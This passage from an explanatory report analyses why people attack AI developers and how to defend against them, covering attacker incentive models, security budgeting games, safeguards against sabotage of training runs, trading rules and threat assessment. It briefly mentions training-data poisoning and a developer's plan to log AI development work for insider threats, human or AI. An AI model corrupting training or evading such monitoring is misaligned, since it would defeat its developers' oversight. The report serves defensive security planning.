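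| Incidents | Grievance | Conviction | Rivalry or career | Direct gain | Indirect profit | Other | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious, or possibly serious | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Other episodes | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Each incident appears once, under the motive that best fits the evidence, so some detail is lost. Ding, for example, appears under rivalry or career, although he presumably also hoped that his start-up would make him rich. The prediction-market cases appear under direct gain because they most resemble the use of stolen news. Wang's apparent wish for disk space and the South Korean man's apparent joke appear under "other".

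Most of the entries are less certain than they look in the count. The evidence about Ding's start-up came out at a trial. Tian admits to some of the interference but disputes the reason, the motives of Li and Moreno-Gama are alleged, and Wang's comes from a news headline. If we counted only motives strongly supported by evidence tested in court, five of the six serious or possibly serious incidents would be in the "unknown" column.

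The six incidents in the first row are too few to give reliable percentages. One case in six is 17%, but even if the six were a random sample of all serious incidents at AI developers, the 95% confidence interval for that share would run from less than 1% to about 64%. A zero is no more informative, because if 39% of all serious incidents were attempts at indirect profit, a random sample of six would still contain none about one time in twenty.

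The six incidents aren't a random sample. They became public because someone went to court, made an arrest or talked to reporters, and five of the six concern insiders. The list also doesn't show how often incidents happen, because that would require a defined group of developers, a fixed period and a systematic search for cases. One newly disclosed incident could make grievance as common as rivalry in the first row.

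The list does show that several motives are possible, since one good example of each is enough for that. The firebombing and the interference at ByteDance, for instance, are evidence that thieves are not the only people who threaten AI developers.

### Why market manipulation has no percentage

We can count cases of market manipulation, but we can't calculate their share of attacks. The American enforcement record described earlier contains six people accused of short and distort, or something close to it, over 26 years. To calculate a share, we would also need a count of all attacks on listed companies during the same period, whatever the motive, found by the same methods.

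The available totals count a different kind of event. A trader who spreads a false rumour about a takeover price usually compromises no information asset, so most of the six defendants would be absent from Verizon's incidents even if the company had perfect information. Dividing six by the number of breaches would therefore not give a meaningful share.

Dividing by the number of listed companies would at least give a meaningful rate of enforcement, but that rate would depend on how many cases the SEC and the Justice Department had the evidence and staff to bring. The true number of schemes could be much higher.

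Attacks that cause real damage might well appear in Verizon's data or a police report, but an analyst using VERIS would code them as Financial, the same category as a ransom attack. Recognising indirect profit requires someone to check who traded before the attack, as investigators did in Dortmund. An incident-response firm restoring a company's servers has no access to brokerage accounts and little reason to ask about them, so probably nobody checked the trading before most of the incidents in these datasets.

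## How to put these motives into a threat model

A threat model describes who might attack an organisation, what they would go after and how they might do it. Security staff use it to decide what to protect first. A developer can include motives without knowing what share of incidents each accounts for, but it needs agreed names for them and some idea of how each affects an attacker's decisions.

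### Existing lists of motives

In 2007 Intel published a library of typical attackers for planning defences. Intel deliberately left out the attackers' motives because its security team thought the defence would be the same whether someone attacked for fame or for money. The team changed its mind after using the library to assess risks. *Understanding Cyberthreat Motivations to Improve Defense* (Casey, 2015) explains the change and defines ten motivations.

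STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression) is a standard format organisations use to exchange data about attackers. Members of OASIS, the standards body that maintains it, approved version 2.1 in June 2021 (OASIS, 2021). The corrected text, *STIX Version 2.1 Errata 01* (OASIS, 2025), includes a list of ten motives that closely follows Intel's.

| Term here | Intel | STIX 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct gain | Personal financial gain | personal-gain |
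| Indirect profit from trading | No separate term | No separate term |
| Grievance | Disgruntlement | revenge |
| Conviction | Ideology | ideology |
| Recognition | Notoriety | notoriety |
| Rivalry between companies | Organisational gain | organizational-gain |
| Rivalry between states | Dominance or ideology | dominance or ideology |

Both lists also cover accidents, coercion, personal satisfaction (such as curiosity or thrill-seeking) and unpredictable acts.

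The lack of a term for trading profit could lead defenders to prepare for the wrong threat. A trader who damages a company to profit from its shares would have to go under personal gain, which OASIS defines as the desire to improve one's own financial status. But Casey expects people with that motive to be indifferent to the damage they cause and, apart from stealing, not to go out of their way to harm the target. The trader needs the harm to make a profit, so a defender who put the Dortmund bomber in this category would prepare for theft instead of deliberate damage.

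Neither list has a term for self-protection, which may have been Nickolas Sharp's motive for planting stories about Ubiquiti. "Unpredictable" is also an odd motive, because it describes the victim's surprise. Casey's example is a group of anarchists who shot at nanotechnology scientists in 2012 because they believed the scientists' work would let governments monitor people's thoughts. Their motive was conviction, but their choice of victims surprised the companies, which had probably prepared for attacks on senior executives.

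The STIX list is open, so a developer can fill the gaps with its own terms. It could add "trading-gain", for example, but anyone receiving its data would need the definition.

Casey's team was surprised by how much it mattered to their analysis to separate an organisation's motive from those of the people working for it. The organisation's motive determines the targets, while the individual's affects what that person does. STIX therefore has separate fields for an attacker's primary, secondary and personal motives, and another for goals. In the Lonestar case, the primary motive would be organisational gain for the rival network, and Daniel Kaye's personal motive would be his fee. But STIX attaches these fields to the attacker, not to each attack, so a single record for Sharp would not show the order in which his motives appeared.

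### When an attack seems worthwhile

A simple model of the attacker's choice compares what the attacker hopes to gain with the expected punishment and the effort:

U = q(D + M + V) − krS − C

The attack is worthwhile to the attacker when U is greater than zero. The table defines the other symbols and gives values for three imaginary attackers. The values are invented for illustration and use an arbitrary scale.

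| Symbol | Meaning | Thief | Trader | Aggrieved insider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q | Chance of success | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| D | Direct gain | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| M | Trading gain | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| V | Value placed on revenge or a cause | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| r | Chance of being caught | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| S | Penalty | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| k | Weight the attacker gives the penalty | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| C | Effort and expense | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
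| **U** | **Net value of attacking** | **0.5** | **0.5** | **0.6** |

For the thief, the sum is 0.3 × 10 − 1 × 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 = 0.5. The insider gains half as much from success but gives punishment a fifth of the weight, so has a slightly stronger incentive to attack.

Doubling the penalty from 4 to 8 lowers U to −1.5 for the thief and the trader, which stops both. It lowers the insider's U only to 0.2, so the insider still attacks. The result would be the same if the penalty stayed at 4 and the insider were certain to be caught. If only the penalty changed, it would have to reach 10 to stop the insider, while 5 is enough for the other two.

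Removing access works better on the insider. If it cuts the insider's chance of success from 0.3 to 0.1, U falls to −0.4. Catching the insider before they do damage has a similar effect, because it lowers q as well as raising r.

The model can also represent mixed motives. Suppose an employee who takes punishment fully seriously (k = 1) could earn 5 by selling files and would also value the revenge at 5. Either reward alone gives a U of −1, but the two together give 0.5. A threat model that lists greed and grievance only in separate rows would miss this person.

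An attacker who wants a public trial or the status of a martyr may have a negative k, so a harsher sentence would make the attack more attractive. The trader's M depends on the share price, which may not move even if the attack succeeds. If the price fell far enough only half the time, M would drop to 5 and U to −1. The cost of the options belongs in C because the trader pays it whether or not the price falls, and the trades leave records that raise r. Traders will therefore usually have less reason to attack than thieves who hope for the same amount.

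### Allowing for what the defender doesn't know

No company knows an employee's V or k. Joshi, Rios and Rios (2019), in *Insider threat modeling*, criticise game-theoretic models in which each side knows the other's preferences, and propose adversarial risk analysis instead. The defender chooses ranges of plausible values for the attacker's preferences and beliefs, draws from those ranges many times, and works out the attacker's best choice each time. The defender then estimates the chance of an attack as the proportion of draws in which attacking is the best choice.

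To apply the method to the aggrieved insider, suppose V is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10 and k anything from 0 to 1, with the other numbers unchanged. Attacking is then worthwhile in 50% of draws. Doubling the penalty reduces this to 26%, and cutting q to 0.1 reduces it to about 6%. In this example, access still matters more than punishment even when the defender doesn't know how angry or reckless the insider is.

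The comparison leaves out that doubling a penalty and cutting someone's chance of success by two-thirds are not equally difficult. A company also has little control over prison sentences.

Joshi and colleagues note that a company may discover an attack without discovering who did it, which leaves the insider free to attack again. They also note that security measures can make employees feel distrusted and look for ways around the rules. In the model, monitoring that raises r may therefore also raise V. If the monitoring doubled the expected penalty but angered the insider enough to raise V from 5 to 6.4, U would be 0.62, slightly higher than before the monitoring began.

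### Dividing a budget between types of attacker

A developer has to divide a limited budget before it knows who will attack, and attackers may be able to see some of what it has done. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower observes it and responds.

Committing first can help the leader. *Playing Games for Security* (Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues, 2008) gives an example in which the leader chooses between a and b and the follower chooses between c and d. The first number in each cell is the leader's payoff.

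| | Follower plays c | Follower plays d |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays a** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **Leader plays b** | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

If both choose at once, the leader plays a, because a gives it more whatever the follower does. The follower then plays c, and the leader gets 2. If the leader commits to b, the follower prefers d and the leader gets 3. If the leader commits to choosing a or b with equal probability, the follower still prefers d, and the leader gets 3.5 on average.

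In a Bayesian Stackelberg game, the leader doesn't know which type of follower it faces, so it assigns each type a probability. It works out how each type would respond to every strategy, then chooses the strategy with the best average result. When Paruchuri and colleagues wrote, Los Angeles International Airport was testing security schedules based on their method. *VCAO* (2026) describes a similar game for deciding where to search an operating system for flaws. Its attackers are state-level groups, opportunists and insiders, each with its own reward for success and penalty if detected.

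Such a game can include the three imaginary attackers. Suppose a developer has $7 million to spend, and the thief and the trader are outsiders. Each $1 million spent on investigators adds 0.2 to the expected penalty, rS, which starts at 2. Each $1 million spent on access controls lowers the insider's chance of success by 0.02 and has no effect on outsiders. Any successful attack costs the developer $100 million.

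The outsiders give up once the expected penalty reaches 2.5, which takes $2.5 million. Stopping the insider takes $6 million of access controls, or $5 million if the developer has also paid for the investigators. Stopping everyone would therefore cost $7.5 million, which is more than the developer has. It has to choose between two plans:

- **Insider first:** spend everything on access controls. The insider gives up, but an outsider attacks with a 30% chance of success.
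- **Outsiders first:** spend $2.5 million on investigators and $4.5 million on access controls. The outsiders give up, but the insider attacks with a 21% chance of success.

| Chance that the would-be attacker is the insider | Expected loss, insider first | Expected loss, outsiders first |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $24 million | $4.2 million |
| 50% | $15 million | $10.5 million |
| 80% | $6 million | $16.8 million |

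Protecting against the insider first becomes the better plan when the chance of facing the insider passes about 59%. If the insider's sabotage would cost $200 million, that threshold drops to about 42%, and the developer in the middle row should protect against the insider first.

The probabilities are the weakest part of the calculation. They can come from the defender's beliefs or from observing a population of attackers, according to *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (2025), but AI developers have no such population to observe. Published shares of insiders motivated by revenge range from 4% to 84%, depending on the type of incident, so they fall on both sides of the 59% line. A developer can still judge whether its best guess is well above or below the line. If the guess is close to the line, the two plans have similar expected losses anyway.

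Another problem with records of past attacks is that they reflect the defences in place at the time. A company with aggressive lawyers and loose access controls would see mostly vengeful insiders, because the lawyers would have deterred the thieves. If it then moved its whole budget to access controls, the thieves might return. Attackers can also disguise what type of attacker they are, as the Dortmund bomber did with a note and Sharp did by posing as an outside hacker.

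With another $500,000, the developer in the example could reduce each attacker's U to exactly zero. That would apparently stop everyone, but the insider would attack if they valued revenge at 5.1 instead of 5. Real security games have the same weakness. *Robust Bayesian Methods for Stackelberg Security Games* found that standard solutions, which assume perfect information, gave defenders poor results when the attacker's payoffs were uncertain.

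Defenders can plan for attackers who usually choose the best option but sometimes make mistakes. *Beyond Best Response* (2026) found that this approach did better than the standard solution even when the defender assumed the wrong pattern of mistakes. The gains were modest, and the assumptions about how rational attackers are came from experiments on physical security. A simpler precaution is to keep some money back for a margin of safety instead of spending just enough to stop each type of attacker in theory.

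*Defense for Advanced Persistent Threat with Inadvertent or Malicious Insider Threats* (2022) analyses a similar game that includes insiders who cause harm by accident. The best defence against them isn't always the best one against malicious insiders, and the paper suggests fairly heavy monitoring when the defender can't tell which kind it faces. That advice is in tension with the warning by Joshi and colleagues about mistrust, because heavy monitoring might catch more mistakes but also give a few people a new grievance.

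### Does deterrence work on insiders?

The case for treating aggrieved insiders differently depends largely on k, the weight they give to punishment. Nobody appears to have measured it directly.

*What Do We Know About the Psychology of Insider Threats?* (Ruohonen and Saddiqa, 2024) reviews 82 peer-reviewed papers. Two of the theories it describes correspond to different parts of the threat model. In deterrence theory, offenders weigh the benefits of a crime against the sanctions, so a company should make sure employees know the penalties. In situational crime prevention, a crime needs a motive and an opportunity, so a company can prevent it by removing either. Access controls reduce the opportunity, and encryption and watermarks weaken the motive by making stolen files less rewarding.

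The review offers little evidence on how well either approach works. Ruohonen and Saddiqa found the studies' theories, methods and data too varied to combine their results statistically, and they know of no readily available public data on insiders who have been caught. Because researchers typically assume, as the review observes, that malicious insiders are more or less rational, their studies can't do much to test that assumption.

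Research on ordinary employees is more encouraging. In a 2009 survey of 269 computer users at eight companies, John D'Arcy, Anat Hovav and Dennis Galletta found that people who expected severe sanctions were less inclined to misuse computer systems. Severity seemed to matter more than the certainty of being caught. A 2019 meta-analysis by Simon Trang and Benedikt Brendel also found that sanctions had an effect overall, and a stronger one on malicious behaviour than on other breaches of security rules. But in much of this research, people say what they would do in an imagined situation, usually one far milder than wrecking an employer's systems. Someone calmly answering a questionnaire may give punishment much more weight than they would on the day they were dismissed.

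In a 2013 review of research on crime in general, however, the criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. The model multiplies r by S, so doubling either has the same effect. If Nagin's conclusion also holds for insiders, the model overstates how much longer sentences deter them. In any case, a company can do more about detection than about sentences.

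Most saboteurs in the 2005 study hadn't considered how severe the consequences could be. This suggests a low k, but only for people who went ahead, because the study didn't include aggrieved employees who were deterred by the thought of prison. The average k among everyone with a grievance could therefore be much higher, and deterrence may already prevent a good deal of sabotage. The fact that some people aren't deterred is a reason to add access controls, but not to give up on penalties.

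The model has not passed any test. It can fit almost any past case, because an analyst can always choose a V large enough to explain an attack. Researchers could check some of its predictions, for instance that harsher sentences would reduce theft for money more than sabotage for revenge. They would need data on attempts, including failed ones, from before and after a change in the law or in company policy.

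### Should defenders plan by capability instead?

Many security specialists would leave motives out of a threat model. In *Modeling Attackers and Their Motives* (Shostack + Friends, 2014), the threat-modelling specialist Adam Shostack argues that people who focus on particular attackers tend to miss others and to misjudge what the attackers they focus on will do next. Even the CIA, with its thousands of analysts, failed to predict the collapse of the Soviet Union. Shostack advises dealing first with the methods attackers use, such as deceptive emails, and not getting "distracted by the motivations."

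Capabilities are easier to plan against than motives because a defense that stops a thief also stops a saboteur with the same tools. RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights sorts attacks by capability into five "operational capacity" categories. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reuse these categories in their work on research secrets.

| Category | Roughly comparable to | Time | Maximum budget |
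|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with fewer resources but significant access | Several months | $1 million |
| OC4: standard operations by leading institutions | 100 specialists with a state's resources | A year | $10 million |
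| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion |

To use the budget game, a developer needs only a rough idea of which types of attacker might target it and how each would respond to a change in the defences. The objection does hold for individual attackers, since a developer will rarely know why a particular person is trying to get in and should stop them whatever the motive.

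A defender also can't tell from an attacker's capability whether the attacker wants to steal something, damage it or attract attention. RAND could leave this question aside because its report covers only the theft of weights, although RAND acknowledges that protecting a model's integrity and availability is important too. The report's list of attack methods omits the poisoning of training data because it is unlikely to help anyone steal weights, but it might be very useful to an aggrieved engineer. A developer could therefore follow every recommendation for OC3 and still have no plan for the sabotage that ByteDance suffered.

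The problem is clearest in the OC3 category, which contains criminal hackers, disgruntled employees, well-resourced terrorists and industrial spies. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint RAND's reason for grouping them, which is that robust defences against them require comparable investment, although the specific measures only partly overlap. RAND therefore recommends all the measures together. A company that can't afford them all has to choose which to adopt first, and that choice depends on which of these attackers it expects and what they want.

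RAND's figures also already reflect motive. Its experts scored how feasible each method of attack was for each category of attacker, and the scores were supposed to account for whether the attacker would be willing to use the method, given the costs and risks, "when necessary to steal model weights." An attacker with a different aim might accept different risks. For example, someone seeking publicity might be willing to attempt an armed break-in, which a spy who wants to remain unnoticed would avoid.

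Some of the attacks described earlier required almost no technical capability. Mark Jakob cut Emulex's share price by more than half with a forged press release, and the man accused of attacking Sam Altman's home allegedly used a bottle of fuel. In the workshop assessments by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, experts judged that even the least capable attackers could obtain research secrets in several ways, including through former employees. When almost anyone could carry out an attack, capability does little to narrow the list of suspects or targets.

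A critic could accept all this and still argue that a developer can leave motives out. The developer could instead list the possible aims, such as copying the weights, spoiling a training run or frightening staff, and plan against each at several levels of capability. This would capture most of the benefit without speculating about employees' feelings. Dan Pastor made a related point in a comment on Shostack's post, writing that motives matter because they lead to objectives against particular assets.

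Motive is still worth recording because it indicates how an attacker will respond to incentives, which a list of aims can't. Two people may want to spoil the same training run, one because a competitor is paying and the other for revenge. The first may stop if the risk of prison rises or the payment falls through. The second may not care about either, but might stop if the company put right whatever wrong they want revenge for. A useful threat model entry therefore records the attacker's aim, capability and motive separately.

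| Attacker | Likely aim | Capability needed | Main reward in the model | Likely response to a higher penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thief | Copy something saleable | OC2 or OC3 | D | Strong |
| Trader | Cause harm or false news that moves the share price | Any, including OC1 | M | Strong |
| Aggrieved insider | Damage a project or embarrass a manager | Access more than skill | V | Probably weak |
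| Believer outside the company | Stop the work or attract attention | Often OC1 | V | Weak, or the reverse of what was intended |
| State-backed spy | Copy research or delay it | OC4 or OC5 | V, and D if paid | Weak if the state can protect the spy |

The entries in the last column are judgements, because the evidence on deterrence is too limited to quantify them. A developer should change them when it learns something specific about a threat. For example, the threat of prison may strongly deter a spy who is an employee with a family and a mortgage nearby, whatever the sponsoring state can offer.

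## What AI developers should do differently

Limiting how much data can leave a server hinders anyone trying to copy model weights, whatever their motive, but it does nothing to stop someone who wants to ruin a training run, frighten staff or move a share price. Unlike a thief, who has to read the weights and get them out of the company, a saboteur only has to change or delete something. An engineer who can't open the finished weights may still be able to edit the code that produces them.

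Some controls work regardless of motive. A rule that two people must approve every change to the training code hinders an engineer who is angry, bribed or convinced that the model is dangerous, and it also catches honest mistakes. Other controls address only one motive. An appeals procedure can help people who feel wronged but won't stop a speculator, and a ban on trading won't prevent revenge. A developer can adopt the approval rule without knowing who might attack the company, but needs at least a rough idea to decide how much to spend on appeals and trading rules.

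### Sabotage of training

Under two-person approval, a change takes effect only after a second qualified person has read and accepted it. A reviewer would have had a chance to notice Davis Lu's lockout code at Eaton. But in a 2013 experiment by Anne Edmundson and colleagues, none of the 30 developers who reviewed a small web application found all seven of its known security flaws. A deliberately disguised change would presumably be harder to catch. The rule still helps because a saboteur has to fool or recruit a colleague, and there is a record of who approved each change.

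Anthropic's published history of its safety policy (2026) lists multi-party authorisation and mandatory code review among the security measures the company was planning in 2024. Their stated purpose was to end standing access to model weights, which defends against theft. Requiring approval for everything that affects training would be far more burdensome, because researchers change experimental code many times a day. A reasonable compromise is to require approval for large training runs and for any code, data or settings that several teams share. Small experiments would remain exposed, and Tian Keyu's former colleagues say the sabotage at ByteDance began with a small project.

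Logs of changes to code and data help investigators work out when a run went wrong and who was responsible, provided the saboteur can't edit them. In a tamper-evident log, each entry contains a short fingerprint computed from the entry before it. If someone alters an old entry, it no longer matches the fingerprint in the next one. A saboteur could recompute all the later fingerprints too, so the company also has to keep copies of the fingerprints somewhere the saboteur can't reach. Logging doesn't prevent harmful changes to the model, which can keep doing damage until somebody notices them.

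Developers save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, because hardware fails. Suppose a run costs $1 million a day and the company saves a checkpoint every six hours. If someone deletes the current model, the company loses at most $250,000 of work. But if someone corrupts the training data and nobody notices for 30 days, every checkpoint from those 30 days is suspect and the company loses $30 million of work, however often it saved. A developer therefore needs old checkpoints as well as frequent ones, and tests that reveal subtle damage early. It also needs to practise restoring checkpoints, since missing or faulty backups made the damage worse in two of CERT's cases.

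Removing access matters most when people leave. Most of the saboteurs in the 2005 study had already left, and most used a compromised, shared or secretly created account. So besides closing the person's own account, the company should change shared passwords and look for accounts that nobody can explain, all before a manager announces the dismissal. It should do the same when people change projects. Wang could delete another department's models in Beijing because his old login still worked.

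Lu's code was set to run when Eaton disabled his account, so removing his access triggered the damage. Before removing an engineer's broad access, a company should check what that engineer's programs do. Cutting people off without warning can also humiliate them and create a new grievance. The procedure looks less like an accusation if the company uses it for everyone, including a popular engineer who resigns.

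No published study appears to compare sabotage rates at companies with and without these controls. The argument for them is based on how past attacks worked, which is good evidence that the controls would have stopped some attacks but doesn't show how many.

### RAND's five security levels

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out what a developer would need to protect its research secrets from each of RAND's five categories of attacker. Each level of protection includes the measures in the levels below it. They don't argue that every developer should reach the top level.

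| Level | Some of what it adds | Effect on daily work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intrusion detection; monitoring software on key devices | Minimal |
| 2 | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it; exit procedures; security training; protection for whistleblowers | Minimal |
| 3 | Formal compartments with code names; no personal devices; background screening; software that flags unusual behaviour | Noticeable |
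| 4 | Two people needed to open the most sensitive material; travel limits; reporting of relationships; review of publications | Likely to reshape how the company operates |
| 5 | Isolated buildings; government-style clearance; no remote work; possibly housing on site | Severe, with security ahead of convenience even in an emergency |

The report gives a hypothetical example of how the levels change an ordinary request. Dr Chen, who helps choose training data, needs to know how a secret training recipe depends on that data. With no controls, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At level 2, the team that owns the recipe sends her a summary. At level 3, the summary must leave out the recipe's techniques and go through a logged channel. The transfer raises an alert because it is the first of its kind. At level 4, two people have to approve the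 transfer, and her copy carries a unique marker that would identify it if it leaked.

The levels are meant to prevent theft and leaks, but several measures at level 4 would also hinder sabotage. Staff with powerful access must take holidays, so that a colleague does their job and may notice something odd. Independent teams must be able to rebuild important software and get an identical result, and the company keeps critical records on media that nobody can overwrite. However, searching bags at the exit does not stop someone who wants to spoil the work inside. Compartments could make sabotage harder to spot, because fewer colleagues would know enough about an experiment to see that it had gone wrong.

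The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues broadly agreed about levels 1 and 2 and the importance of insiders. They disagreed about costly physical measures such as soundproofing and shielded buildings. Some cybersecurity specialists doubted these were worth the money, while most of those with intelligence backgrounds thought they were essential for defending against states. The recorder hidden at OpenAI is a reason to take physical surveillance seriously, but a shielded building wouldn't necessarily have kept it out. Regular searches of meeting rooms, which Anthropic included in its 2024 plans, would address that problem more directly and cost much less.

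### What developers promise

In May 2025 Anthropic explicitly removed "sophisticated insiders" and "state-compromised insiders" from the scope of its ASL-3 Security Standard, a set of protections for models that might help people make chemical or biological weapons. According to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company was mainly worried about large numbers of people getting access to a model without safeguards. It thought this was more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the safeguards than through theft. It also thought so few employees could steal a model that they would not change the risk much.

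That may be right about weapons, but it doesn't help with sabotage, which one employee can carry out without stealing anything. It also doesn't cover the commercial loss if a competitor obtains the weights.

The current version of the policy, in force since 8 July 2026, commits Anthropic to protections at least as strong as ASL-3. It also recommends a much higher standard for the whole industry once AI can automate AI research. Under that standard, even malicious employees with the greatest possible access, including the chief executive, should not be significantly better able to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it can't commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

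For that stage, Anthropic plans an "eyes on everything" system that would log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for security threats, worrying behaviour by insiders (human or AI) and training that departs from the company's published principles for its models. This would address sabotage more directly than a limit on copying. But the plan doesn't show that the system would work, and the company describes the goals in its safety roadmap as public targets rather than hard commitments.

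Other developers have also focused on theft. In August 2025 xAI claimed that its security was sufficient to prevent theft by a motivated non-state actor, a claim that does not cover states. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework tied dangerous capabilities to RAND's security levels for model weights. Both companies may have revised these documents since.

### Preventing grievances from escalating

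A developer can also try to give people fewer reasons to attack. *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threats*, a Software Engineering Institute study by Moore, Perl and colleagues (2016), examined three incidents involving disgruntled insiders. All three insiders felt that their organisations supported them poorly, though only one had bad relations with colleagues.

Moore and colleagues then surveyed insider-threat specialists at 23 organisations. On the survey's five-point scales, organisations where staff seemed to feel one point better supported had misbehaviour scores about one point lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.41 to 2.71. A one-point difference in perceived fairness went with a difference of about a third of a point in misbehaviour scores.

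These figures are weak evidence that support prevents sabotage. One person at each organisation estimated both how colleagues felt and how often they misbehaved, so a specialist who liked the employer might have rated it well on both. Only 22% of respondents answered every question, and the researchers filled the gaps with statistical estimates. Frequent misbehaviour could also make managers less supportive. Moore and colleagues say the result can't be generalised to other organisations.

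The study also simulates a workforce of about 1,000 over 20 years, in which better morale halves insider incidents from about six to three. The model assumes that 0.2% of disgruntled employees will start an attack each year, so fewer disgruntled employees must mean fewer attacks. The simulation therefore illustrates the researchers' hypothesis but doesn't test it.

A 1990 study by Jerald Greenberg of three American factories provides better evidence about cause and effect. Two of the factories cut pay by 15% for ten weeks. Employee theft rose at both, but much less at the one where managers explained the cut fully and sympathetically. Stealing from a factory is very different from sabotaging a training run, but the study suggests that explaining an unwelcome decision can reduce retaliation even when the decision stays the same.

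For an AI developer, fairness includes how credit and processors are allocated. The developer could publish its rules for allocating computing time, record contributions to each project and let someone outside the team hear complaints. The reasons for Tian's sabotage at ByteDance are disputed, so we can't say that an appeal would have prevented it. But such procedures are cheap, and worth having even if they prevent no sabotage. They shouldn't reward threats, for example by giving more processors to an engineer who threatens to damage a project.

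Supportive management can't replace access controls, because some people will remain angry after a fair hearing. *Reducing Insider Risk Through Positive Deterrence* likewise presents it as a complement to rules and monitoring.

### Trading on harm

Listed companies commonly forbid staff to trade company shares during blackout periods, such as the weeks before an earnings report. A 2000 study by Carr Bettis, Jeffrey Coles and Michael Lemmon found that 78% of the American companies in its sample had blackout periods and that these suppressed trading by insiders. This is reasonably good evidence that blackouts restrain executives who obey company rules, but they are unlikely to deter an employee willing to sabotage a model for money.

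A developer should also start a trading blackout when it discovers a serious breach. Equifax took about six weeks to announce its breach after discovering it, which gave people who knew plenty of time to trade. The blackout has to cover more than the staff who have been officially told. A rule covering only the people Equifax had told about the breach would have missed Sudhakar Reddy Bonthu, who worked it out for himself.

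A restricted list names other companies whose shares staff may not trade. AI developers need one because their employees may know about a huge order for chips or a failed partnership before investors do. In 2024 a jury found Matthew Panuwat, a former executive at the drug company Medivation, liable for insider trading after he learned that Medivation was about to be bought and purchased options in a similar company. The wording of Medivation's policy mattered because it covered the securities of other listed companies, and the SEC relied partly on it. Panuwat appealed.

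Bans on prediction-market bets should cover model releases, research results and anything else that an employee can influence or learn about at work. They are hard to enforce because traders can use pseudonymous accounts. Their main benefit may be that employees can no longer claim they didn't know the rule. There is no good evidence yet on how many bets they prevent.

None of these rules binds an outsider who spreads a lie about the company, but a fast, accurate public statement can help. After a forged Emulex press release in 2000, Nasdaq halted trading, the company denied the story, and the shares recovered most of their loss by the end of the day. In 2016, a forged statement about the French construction company Vinci briefly cut its share price by about 18%, and the shares recovered most of that loss the same day after a denial.

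A denial that turns out to be wrong may do more damage than the rumour. Good logs also help a developer quickly establish whether anyone altered a model or copied its weights, so it can respond without guessing. If the harm is real, an honest statement won't restore the share price, but it shortens the period in which people with inside knowledge can trade on it.

### Threats of violence

Threat assessment means investigating whether a person is moving towards violence and then trying to stop them, by anything from a conversation to an arrest. It looks at what the person has done, because threatening words are a poor guide. A US Secret Service study by Robert Fein and Bryan Vossekuil, published in 1999, examined 83 people who had attacked a prominent person in the United States or come close to it. Fewer than a tenth had sent a direct threat to the target or the police. Buying a weapon, looking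 for the target's home and travelling there are more informative than an angry message.

The best results come from services that can offer treatment. At Britain's Fixated Threat Assessment Centre, police and psychiatric staff work together on cases of people obsessed with politicians or the royal family. David James and colleagues reported in 2010 that 86% of the first 100 people the centre assessed had a psychotic illness, and that concern fell to a low level in 80% of cases after it intervened. The centre was rating its own work, and nobody knows how many of these people would have become violent without it. A company can't compel treatment, but it can bring in a service that knows how to arrange it.

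Physical protection works regardless of what the attacker believes. A developer can help staff remove their home addresses from public websites and improve their gates and lighting, and it can give them someone to call at night. It should offer this to researchers and office staff as well as the chief executive, since an attacker who finds one house guarded may look for another. The fire at Sam Altman's home got no further than a gate, but one case is weak evidence of how much protection gates provide.

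### Did Anthropic build a system to track activists?

In September 2026 several reports said that Anthropic was building a system to monitor people who oppose AI. Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows* traces the claim to Boguslaw's original investigation in The American Prospect. His main evidence was a podcast recorded the year before, an Anthropic job advertisement and a statement the company made to The Wall Street Journal.

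In the podcast, an Anthropic security manager described a protest near a meeting that one of the company's executives was attending. The organisers had brought the protest forward, and Samdesk, which sells alerts about such events, gave Anthropic about an hour's notice. Anthropic's security staff took the executive to a hotel by another route and through a service entrance. The podcast also describes a goal of moving from reacting to threats towards "proactive and predictive and preventative" work. The advertisement sought an intelligence specialist to track and investigate threats including terrorism, crime and "activism".

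Anthropic did not answer the Prospect's request for comment. Boguslaw instead quotes the company's July statement to the Journal: "We track concerning behavior over time through a person-of-interest process". The company said this helped it notice escalation early.

The evidence supports part of the claim. Anthropic watches for protests near its executives, tracks some individuals and reports some of them to the police. None of the quoted material shows a system for identifying people by their opposition to AI or predicting crimes from their opinions. "Pre-crime" is the Prospect's description. Taking an executive to a side door is a sensible precaution that doesn't stop anyone from protesting.

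The advertisement is more troubling, because it lists activism alongside terrorism without distinguishing a lawful march from a plan to hurt someone. A specialist who followed it literally could keep files on peaceful critics. Anthropic could fix much of this by limiting the job to threats, trespass, violence and disruption near named people or buildings, letting someone outside the security team check the files, and deleting them when a concern proves unfounded.

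Reports to the police need similar limits. Boguslaw describes a man who told Claude that he had a rifle and had Anthropic's chief executive "in his sights". Anthropic reported him but refused to show the police his messages, citing its policy. The man later said he had been joking. Withholding messages protects users' privacy, but it left the police to judge a threat without reading it. In November, however, Anthropic gave the FBI the message from the man in South Korea.

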